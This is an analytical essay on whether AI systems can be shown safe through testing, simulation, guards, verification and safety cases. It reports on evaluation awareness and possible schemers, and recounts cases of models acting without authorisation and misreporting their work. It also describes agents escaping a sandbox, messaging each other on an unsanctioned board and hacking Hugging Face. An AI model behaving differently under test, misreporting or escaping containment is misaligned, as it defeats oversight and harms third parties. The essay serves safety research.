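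Testing works well for modest targets, and neither paper argues against it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. When Littlewood and Strigini revisited their paper in 2011, they objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from it. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can pay for.

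Language models are easier to test at this scale than flight computers because developers can run thousands of copies at once, which makes three million short conversations practical. Littlewood and Strigini found that cheaper computing had also made large numbers of tests practical for ordinary software, but that the doubt then shifted to whether the simulated environment was faithful and whether the method of marking answers right or wrong could be trusted. When the software is a language model, another language model usually does the marking.

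### Changing conditions

A company can't sample the conditions of use before people start using the system, and those conditions keep changing afterwards. Users find new tasks for a model, developers connect it to new tools, and attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured some of this drift in ChatGPT. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and its successor. Some of that variation came from OpenAI's changes to the instructions it gives the model, so not all of it reflects what users did.

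The bank Nubank simulates customers to screen new versions of its service agents. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, and the simulations have caught real faults, including failed calls to other software. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) explains that any tool that could change an account returns an invented response. The simulations therefore don't test how the real systems respond, how long they take or what lasting changes they make. Even if a batch of 100 has no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Nubank uses the simulations to choose versions for a live trial, then decides which to release based on the trial's results.

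### Tests that look like tests

A model may also behave differently because its input looks like a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI looked for signs of it in GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about whoever might be checking its work.

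| Sign | Ordinary use | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classes the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning says this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 62–76% of alignment tests |

The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". It also had the whole transcript, so the model may find a test harder to recognise while working on it. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, although the monitors judged that reasoning about being tested affected its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated ordinary use.

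The effect on a measured failure rate could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 conversations when it detects no sign of a test, and never when it does. If it detects 99 per cent of tests, it will miss 1,000 in a run of 100,000, and testers should expect to see about one failure. They would estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000, but the rate in ordinary use would be nearly 100 times higher. This is a saferous model in Ebtekar and colleagues' sense, with "this looks like a test" as the condition, and running more of the same tests won't expose it.

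### Fixing and retesting

The rule of three applies to one finished system, tested once, but in practice developers test a model, train away the failures and test it again.

A model with a true failure rate of three in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. If developers produce 20 such versions and test each one on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Reusing the same questions makes a misleading pass more likely, because a repair may work only on those questions. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, against jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier rounds. This is a sensible way to check that known weaknesses stay fixed, but it gives no estimate of how many others there are, so OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks.

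A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Training changes weights throughout a network, so a repair to a model is much less contained than a repair to one line of code. The models trained on insecure code and then on good conversations passed the standard questions but still misbehaved when given a cue.

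Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes a subtler version of the problem. Developers may notice alarming statements in a model's written reasoning and add training examples in which the reasoning looks nicer. Each decision may be reasonable, but after enough rounds they have in effect trained the model to keep alarming statements out of its reasoning. This removes the evidence and possibly leaves the cause in place. Apollo says nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable.

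### Extrapolating to rarer failures

A language model's answer to a query varies from one run to the next, so a query that gets a harmless answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each test query instead of recording a single pass or fail. They then extrapolate to queries more dangerous than any in the test, using extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood.

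The calculation converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest. It fits a straight line to those scores against ln n, where one query in n scores at least that high, and extends the line to larger n. In effect, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. For example:

| One query in | −ln p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | measured |
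| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |

If testers in this invented example had asked each of 1,000 queries once, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. But the forecast implies that a set of 100,000 queries probably includes one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

In the main experiment, the researchers had an AI model write queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two versions of Anthropic's Claude and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction,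 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

These forecasts mostly concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or a key word in it, which takes little compute to calculate but only approximates useful help to a criminal. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as later ones. It addresses Butler and Finelli's problem, the shortage of tests, but not changing conditions or evaluation awareness. Testers also have to name the behaviour before they can measure its probability.

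### Simulating a release

Williams and colleagues address the other problems by testing models on real conversations. They take conversations between users and the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. The share of bad replies is used to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. The same graders then check the forecast against real use.

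They tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they finalised forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the measurements from real use, although they had updated the method after the model came out. The other three tests were retrospective.

The forecasts were best at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts. Signs of evaluation awareness appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in ordinary use, presumably because the prompts came from ordinary use.

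The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that their method would beat assuming no change, but for GPT-5.4 it did not. Many rates had barely moved, which made that assumption hard to beat. Their worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

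They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real software. When they removed those differences from the calculation, the largest error fell to a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation without understanding how the network generalizes.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, because their actions change files and other systems that later actions depend on. The researchers say they can't fully recreate the outside world, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they want to forecast. They had a second AI model simulate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time and a library of real tool responses. A judge model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5 per cent of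 the time, up from 11.6 per cent without these aids, where guessing would give 50 per cent. But the researchers had adjusted the prompts over eight rounds, and GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the sessions, so another judge might do better.

The simulation covers only situations like those in old conversations. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in a model's capabilities. They acknowledge that a million conversations will probably not reveal a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The graders rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so they would miss more deception if models stopped reasoning openly.

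Deployment simulation does better on the four tests than most methods of forecasting behaviour from the training data. It gives numerical forecasts, and its makers publish the errors, say where it applies, and have checked it on a new model. But it fails the requirement that the forecast come before the system exists, so a developer can use it to decide whether to release a model but not whether to train one.

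### Assessments during training

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposed in July 2026 that outsiders should examine the training run as well as the finished model. Its main concern is the kind of schemer that Carlsmith described. Apollo argues that a schemer can escape detection only if it chooses well when to scheme and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations. A finished model may have both properties, but a partly trained one may lack one or the other, so the warning signs could be visible for a while and then disappear.

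The proposal has three parts, in which outside assessors would:

- test saved copies of the model from different points in training;
- inspect the training data, including the tasks and rewards in reinforcement learning;
- review a log of what the developers noticed during training and how they responded.

Assessors could see from the log how often developers had trained away a warning sign, which would address the problem of repeated fixing. They could do most of their work while training continued, so it need not delay a release. Companies will worry about exposing trade secrets, and Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or short stretches of a current one.

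Apollo reports no trials of the idea and says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also plans to run such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. Testing an unfinished model is still a measurement, but it could give developers a reason to stop before they have spent the whole training budget.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a simulation with more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute used different tests and found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks without authorisation. The two sets of tests ranked the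 models in opposite orders on closely related behaviour, and we have no theory that predicts which result will carry over to a new situation.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored worse than its predecessor in two of OpenAI's safety evaluations. The reports don't name the evaluations or give the scores.

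Testing stopped a flawed model from reaching the public, but OpenAI found the flaw only after training the model and didn't know the cause. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company now plans to investigate what made the model worse. The flaw may have come with an improvement. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a difficult task, and Jain described a tension between persistence and staying within bounds. Engineers often face such trade-offs, and with a predictive theory they can calculate how much of one quality they will lose by improving the other, but OpenAI had to build the model to find out.

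### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, a test caused the kind of harm it was meant to measure. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack, using agents confined to a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from outside systems. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

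The incident followed two warnings involving Artifactory, a server that stores software packages. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents used the server to communicate with one another. In early July, agents compromised the same server and caused an outage. The agents that reached Hugging Face escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, another safety group. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Redwood Research says that redactions removed important information from the published account, and that the investigators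 didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

The incident undermines the statistics of testing as well as its safety. The rule of three requires independent trials, and 1,200 agents that share messages are closer to one trial than to 1,200. Even if copies of a model don't communicate, whatever makes one fail will tend to make the others fail too, because they have the same weights.

The incident also bears on whether people can learn from failures as they happen. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI took about five more days to work out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then tightened its controls and paused some training, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. On 20 September, an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot.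 Mint reports that a monitor flagged the contact after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The monitoring was evidently faster than in July, but this failure happened during training, before any test of a finished model could have caught it.

The full extent of the July incident may not be known yet. *An OpenAI Agent Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face*, a personal blog post, reports in a 13 October update that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations. That figure needs confirmation from OpenAI.

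### The case for relying on trials

Medicine relies on far less theory than bridge-building does. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Regulators approve a new drug mainly because it worked in trials, which begin with a few dozen people and often end with a few thousand. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect, it could still affect up to about one in 1,000 people. So regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, and sometimes withdraw a drug.

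Software companies release new versions in stages for similar reasons. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes the usual steps. In a shadow deployment, the new model answers real requests, but only the engineers see its answers. In a canary release, which comes next, users see the new model's answers to a small fraction of requests, and engineers return to the old version if anything goes wrong. The paper cites a study of practitioners whose title includes the words "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

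Staged release answers several of the objections to testing. The requests come from real use, so the model has no artificial test to recognise. The number of trials is also large. A service that sends 1 per cent of its 100 million daily requests to a new model collects a million trials a day. Three days with no failures would put the failure rate below one in a million, without any theory. Ordinary software has demonstrated very high reliability in use. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year.

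However, they add that this was before a large outage on 15 January 1990. Years of good service had not ruled out a failure on that scale. A staged release works best for failures that are frequent, visible and small, because engineers can notice them early and go back to the old version. A drug usually harms patients one at a time and can't behave better during the trial than afterwards. If an AI agent breaks into another company, switching it off an hour later doesn't undo the break-in. Shadow deployment is also less useful for agents than for chatbots. Engineers can't see what an agent would have done next if they block its actions, and if they allow the actions, it is no longer a shadow deployment.

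Whether testing is enough therefore depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a wrongful refund costs a company $50, 30,000 clean trials would limit the expected loss to about half a cent per request, and few companies would ask for a theory of generalization before accepting that. If a failure would be irreversible, the tolerable rate may be too low to establish with any feasible number of trials. Littlewood and Strigini thought developers of such systems could decline to deploy them, or deploy them with openly limited confidence. Developers could also set a less demanding requirement at first, but Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that society should then treat the choice as a political decision about acceptable risk, instead of "stretching the technical evidence beyond what it could prove".

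## Can a system be made safe without predicting how its network generalizes?

A system can be safe even if one part is unpredictable, as long as the other parts limit the harm that part can do. Suppose the company with the refund model puts a short conventional program between the model and its bank account. The program pays a refund only if the order exists, it hasn't already been refunded, and the amount is no more than the customer paid. It also pays out no more than $2,000 a night. Even before training the model, the company knows that wrongful refunds can cost at most $2,000 a night. It can know this without forecasting what the model will do, but it must be sure that the model can't reach the money by another route.

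### The dependability argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the general case for designs like this in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. They start from the traditional rule that the people who build a critical system must understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, and testing can reach only a small fraction of its possible inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat the network as untrusted and rely on conventional components around it. They contrast this with a "trustworthiness" view, which holds that analysing, testing and restricting a network can provide some assurance about the network itself, and they see merit in both views.

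A model here is the description of its surroundings that a system uses to predict what will happen and choose what to do. The designer of a simple controller works out its model in advance as a set of equations, but a self-driving car has to build its model as it drives. Neural networks interpret the camera images, programmed software assembles the results into a map of the road and everything on it, and another part of the car uses the map to plan. Engineers can add a guard, a conventional program that simulates each planned action against the map and blocks the unsafe ones. They can check the guard very thoroughly, but if the networks miss a pedestrian, the pedestrian won't be on the map, and the guard won't block a plan to drive through that spot.

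One solution is to give the guard a simpler model that doesn't depend on the networks. Automatic emergency braking works this way. Radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and physics gives the distance the car needs to stop:

d = v²/2μg

Here v is the speed, μ the grip of the tyres and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 80 miles per hour (36 metres per second) with a μ of 0.7, the car needs about 93 metres to stop. On a wet road with a μ of 0.4, it needs 163 metres. Like the beam formula, this formula passes the four tests, and it holds regardless of the driving network's plan. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can give strong assurance for such a brake within a narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour.

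Simple guards are crude. An emergency brake may stop the car for a cardboard box that it could have driven over, and the car behind may then hit the stopped car. The brake also does nothing about hazards outside its domain. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a middle layer, a second network-based system with a different model from the first. This layer might detect the box early, treat it as an unknown obstruction and change lanes. Nobody can prove that the layer works, but it only has to make emergency braking rarer.

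In the longer term they would like to assure the car's main model. Ordinary perception works backwards from an image to the objects that caused it. They propose that the car instead use its model to predict what the sensors will report next, then correct the model when the prediction is wrong. A large error would also be a sign that the model no longer fits the road. This could reveal some mistakes in time for the car to slow down, though it would not forecast them before anyone builds the car. They describe this kind of perception as a challenge for the future.

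### When the guard is also a network

The argument gets weaker as AI does more of the work. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) places systems on a line from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". If a system has one specific purpose, engineers can list its hazards and design a guard for each. General-purpose language models that write software, deal with customers and operate computers are at the "AI does everything" end. Correct results for such work are hard even to specify, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking the work will probably take more AI. Their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), describes only weak guards for general-purpose systems, covering broad properties such as ethics, law and reputation.

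Some tasks avoid this problem because their answers are much easier to check than to find. If a language model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a conventional program can check every step and reject the proof if any step fails. Users can rely on an accepted proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

When the checker has to be a network, its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 and the checker misses one harmful answer in 100. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer gets through once in 100,000 requests. But if the checker misses half of this particular model's harmful answers, the rate is one in 2,000. Two language models trained on much the same text could easily share blind spots. Bloomfield and Rushby say that diverse components generally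 make systems more reliable, but that it is difficult to show how much they help in a particular case. A company could measure the combined rate directly, but it would need 300,000 requests without a failure to establish a rate of one in 100,000. It would also have to assume that both networks would behave the same way on later requests, which is itself a prediction about how they generalize.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that aligning opaque models is intractable and that developers should stop trying, which is a stronger conclusion than their evidence supports. In 2024 they wrote that language models have no explicit model of the world and are "completely unpredictable". But Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of most large changes in ChatGPT's misbehaviour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board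 game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for implicit models of this kind but don't think anyone can rely on them. Their practical advice is sound either way, because a guard is useful even around a network that people partly understand.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Their proposal has three components:

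- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For example, a network might choose each dose for an insulin pump. In the world model, one unit of insulin lowers the patient's blood sugar by between 1.5 and 3 millimoles per litre, and the specification requires blood sugar to stay at or above 4. The verifier uses the strongest effect, so if blood sugar is now 10, it approves any dose up to (10 − 4)/3, or 2 units. The guarantee holds however the network chose the dose, even if the patient is unlike anyone in its training data.

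But exercise can make insulin work more strongly. If the patient has been running and one unit now lowers blood sugar by 4, an approved dose of 2 units takes them from 10 to 2, which is dangerously low. The verifier's arithmetic was correct, but the world model was wrong for this patient.

The same thing holds in general. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of breaking the specification is at most ε according to the world model, and that the model's probability for any event is wrong by at most e. Then

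real risk ≤ ε + e

If ε is one in a million but the world model can be wrong by 1 per cent, the guarantee limits the risk only to about 1 per cent. So the world model is the component that needs a validated theory. Dalrymple and colleagues would reduce the danger by using several world models, or a range of them, and by overestimating harmful effects where possible. They also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. That is feasible for an insulin pump, because doctors have measured how insulin works in many patients. It is much harder for an assistant that reads a company's email and acts on it.

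Dalrymple and colleagues write that a rigorous theory of how networks generalize might let developers extrapolate from limited tests to a broader range of conditions. But they prefer world models for powerful systems because of the limits of testing, including the risk that a deceptive system could recognise a test.

### Objections to proofs about open-ended tasks

One objection is that a formal specification leaves out much of what people need. Shaw (2026) makes this point about software in general in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, but it also applies to guaranteed safe AI. She distinguishes between what people need, the requirement they write down, and the formal specification for the machine. A proof shows only that the program meets the specification, and many needs never reach it because people don't think to mention them or can't put them into words. "Never refund more than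 the customer paid" is easy to formalize, but "be considerate to a customer whose husband has just died" isn't. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is hard to formalize in general, though they cite theoretical proposals for doing so.

Another problem is what the proof leaves out. Shaw describes how the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file in July 2024 and caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated its latest release of code months earlier, but the fault was in the new data. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, makes the related point that engineers who have proved software correct would still need to know whether the models behind the proof were valid and applicable, and how far to trust the tools that produced it.

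Another problem is that formal methods can verify small networks but not ones as large as those in a self-driving car, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. A design like the insulin pump's avoids this problem because the verifier checks each dose without analysing the network.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, supports the general approach but thinks its builders have underestimated the task. He argues that a safety case always depends on a theory of the device. A locomotive's safety case, for instance, can ignore streets, fields and beaches because a locomotive runs on rails. He thinks a tractable theory of a large neural network is impossible because it would have to list billions of weights. But the same argument would rule out the gas laws, which ignore individual molecules. Zhu and colleagues' compressed updates also suggest that what a network learns in fine-tuning can be much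 simpler than its list of weights.

Worden's more useful point is that a world model that can veto an AI system's actions has to predict how people and institutions will react, because the system can do harm by persuading, misleading or embarrassing people as well as by moving objects. No theory of society comes close to passing the four tests. For an agent that deals mainly with people, the proposal therefore replaces the need for a theory of neural networks, which researchers have at least begun, with the need for a theory of society, which may be harder to find.

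Judging by Worden's paper, a world model that could act as a guardrail for a general-purpose AI was still at the design stage in January 2026. Investors were putting large sums into companies that build world models, but most descriptions of these models focused on the physical world. Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, had proposed a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the risks of another system's actions, but had not defined exactly how much of the world its model should cover.

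### A certificate for small changes

For some narrow properties, a proof can cover a large network without any model of the outside world. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 how to do this with randomized smoothing. They make many copies of an image, add random noise to each one, run the network on all of them and take the most common label. The noise for each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up B to a share p_B, no change to the image smaller than R can alter the result:

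R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The formula works because changing the image by a distance r only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and B's share rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). If A starts with 99 per cent and B with 1, a change of 0.5 leaves A with at least 91 per cent and B with at most 9. At 1.16 both could reach 50 per cent, so the guarantee ends there. The shares are estimated by sampling, so the certificate is slightly uncertain, and in the original experiments it held with 99.9 per cent confidence.

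The distance r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A standard ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 pixel values, so a change of 1.16 spread evenly alters each by 0.003, which is less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Making the whole photograph brighter by 0.1 moves it a distance of 39, more than 30 times as far. Requiring even a small radius lowers accuracy. In one ImageNet test, the smoothed network labelled 67 per cent of photographs correctly, but only 49 per cent correctly with a radius of at least 0.5.

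This guarantee requires no theory of how the network generalizes, and it applies even to an image from an unfamiliar source. But it covers only whether the label stays the same for slightly altered versions of the image, not whether the label is right, so a network that confidently calls a cat a dog can get a certificate for that label. A similar certificate for the refund model might cover a few misspelled words, but it could not show that the model will treat a request the same way when no supervisor is there to approve the payment.

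### What a safety case rests on

Companies can combine guards, certificates and tests in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how people build one. They start with a claim about the whole system and break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence, such as a proof or a set of test results. They also give an argument for why that evidence supports the claim.

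For the refund system, the main claim might be that the company can safely leave it running overnight. The smaller claims could include these:

| Claim | Evidence | Does it depend on how a network generalizes? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds cost at most $2,000 a night | Proof or tests of the payment program | No |
| The model can't reach the money another way | Security review, and tests of the model's hacking ability | Partly: the model may be better at hacking than the tests showed |
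| Fewer than one refund in 1,000 is wrongful | 3,000 test requests without a failure | Yes: overnight requests may differ from the tests |
| The model makes no more mistakes than human staff | Comparison on past requests | Yes: later requests may differ |
| Customers don't receive abusive replies | A second model checks every reply | Yes, for both models |

Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases rely on predictable components. Engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification, list the ways it can fail and show that the design deals with each one. AI developers, by contrast, discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They often lack an agreed right answer to test against, so they argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. A supplier may also update the model without notice, leaving the company with evidence about a model it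 no longer uses.

The claim that the model can't reach the money another way is partly an inability argument. Such arguments are attractive because a model can't misuse an ability it lacks, whatever its goals. But they get weaker as models improve, and they depend on testers having found the model's full abilities. Conventional components can also fail against a capable model, as the package server Artifactory did in the Hugging Face intrusion.

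A safety case can also look coherent to reviewers who don't really understand the system or its risks. Bloomfield worries that automated tools will produce such cases. He proposes that decision-makers state their own understanding explicitly so that others can challenge it.

A system can be made safe without predicting how its network generalizes if any harm must pass through something a conventional program can measure, such as a payment, a braking distance or a dose. In other systems, people have to predict a different component instead, such as the network that perceives the road, the model that checks replies or the world model behind a proof. This helps if they understand that component better than the original network, as is the case with insulin dosing. It helps much less with a general-purpose agent, because any program simple enough to verify may be unable to distinguish the agent's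 harmful actions from its useful ones.

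## What partial theory would be enough?

A theory is accurate enough for a decision if its likely errors would not change the decision. The steel beam would not have bent until the stress reached four times the engineer's estimate, so the engineer did not need a better formula. AI developers face at least four decisions that a partial theory could support: whether to train on a dataset, whether to trust a small model as a guide to a large one, whether a particular dangerous kind of failure is rare enough, and when to stop relying on a model because conditions have changed. Some of these decisions need far more accuracy than others.

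### Screening a dataset

Before training, the developer wants to know the probability that a dataset will make some misbehaviour noticeably more common. The forecast's required accuracy depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose it costs $1,000 to train a small model on the dataset and test it, and $50,000 to repair a large model after training it on a bad dataset. If the small trial would reveal the problem, running it saves money on average whenever the probability of a problem is above 1,000/50,000, or 2 per cent.

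Chen and colleagues' four-signal formula gives an average dataset a 12 per cent chance of trouble, so the developer would run the trial. The chance falls to 2 per cent only for a dataset about one standard deviation cleaner than average on both of its scores. If each score follows a bell curve, at most one dataset in six is that clean. A better forecasting method would put more of the harmless datasets below 2 per cent, and it wouldn't have to identify which weights change or predict what the model will say in any particular conversation.

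The formula's main gap is that it doesn't cover how a particular model responds to a particular dataset. Theorists may eventually fill this gap, since Simon and colleagues list predictive tools for dataset design among the concrete goals of learning mechanics.

### Carrying a result from a small model to a large one

Developers test most safety methods on small models because large ones are expensive. They then need to predict how often the large model will misbehave. Engineers solve the equivalent problem in wind tunnels by matching the Reynolds number, and μP similarly helps developers carry learning rates over from small models to large ones. A similarity law for dispositions would specify what to hold fixed as models grow, so that a tendency such as sycophancy stays the same or changes by a known amount. Developers could use such a law without knowing what causes the sycophancy.

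Without such a law, developers can fit a line to small models and extend it. If x is the logarithm of a model's size and σ is the scatter of n measured models around the line, the standard error of a forecast for a new model is

s = σ√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Suppose the developers measure the base-10 logarithm of the misbehaviour rate in models with 1, 3.2, 10 and 32 billion parameters, and the scatter is 0.2. The standard error of the forecast, s, is 0.32 for a model with 100 billion parameters and 0.46 for one with a trillion. At a trillion parameters, about two forecasts in three would therefore be within a factor of three of the true rate.

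That would be good enough for many decisions, but it assumes that the trend stays linear, which four points can't establish. On the Hindsight Neglect task, accuracy fell as smaller models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Wind-tunnel engineers know that the match between a scale model and the full-size aircraft fails when the air starts to compress. A similarity law for dispositions would likewise need to specify when its predictions fail.

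The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten alignment failures. It reports that the best method for reducing deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is encouraging, but going from 32 billion parameters to a trillion is a much larger increase. The result also doesn't show how to predict which remedies will carry over.

### Bounding the rate of one dangerous failure

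Suppose a company will release an agent only if it is 99.9 per cent confident that the agent causes a certain kind of harm in fewer than one task in a million. A theory predicts the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate, and its error is normally distributed with standard deviation s. An error of 1 means that the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten. A normal variable is more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean only once in 1,000 times, so the company needs

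predicted log₁₀ of the rate ≤ −6 − 3.09s

| s | Two forecasts in three are right to within a factor of | Predicted rate needed | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 10⁻⁶·³ | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10⁻⁷·⁵ | 35 |
| 1 | 10 | 10⁻⁹·¹ | 1,200 |
| 2 | 100 | 10⁻¹²·² | 1.5 million |

With an s of 0.5, the theory is useful. The developers have to get the agent's forecast failure rate about 35 times lower than the rate they need, which is a large margin but perhaps an achievable one. With an s of 2, they would need a forecast of less than one failure in a trillion tasks, and they could not check a theory at such low rates. Each reduction of 0.1 in s halves the margin.

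The calculation depends on the far tail of the error, where a normal curve is least reliable. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare harmful answers were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. If the errors were normal, that would imply an s of about 0.9 and a typical error of a factor of five or six. The average error was a factor of about 50, so very large misses were more common than a normal curve predicts, and a margin of 3.09s would have been too small.

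Testing can make up for some of a theory's inaccuracy. If a theory with an s of 1 predicts a failure rate of 10⁻⁷·⁵, it gives only 93 per cent confidence that the true rate is below one in a million. If the agent then completes three million independent tests without a failure, Bayes's rule raises that confidence to about 99.9 per cent. Reaching the same confidence by testing alone would take 6.9 million tests without a failure. The theory's prediction provides the prior reason for confidence that Littlewood and Strigini said a short test requires.

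The theory can cover just one kind of harm and ignore everything else the agent does, but someone must first specify that harm and where the inputs come from. The source of the inputs matters because a harm rate of one in a million on ordinary requests becomes one in 1,000 if attackers make the triggering requests 1,000 times as common.

### Signalling that a model has left its domain

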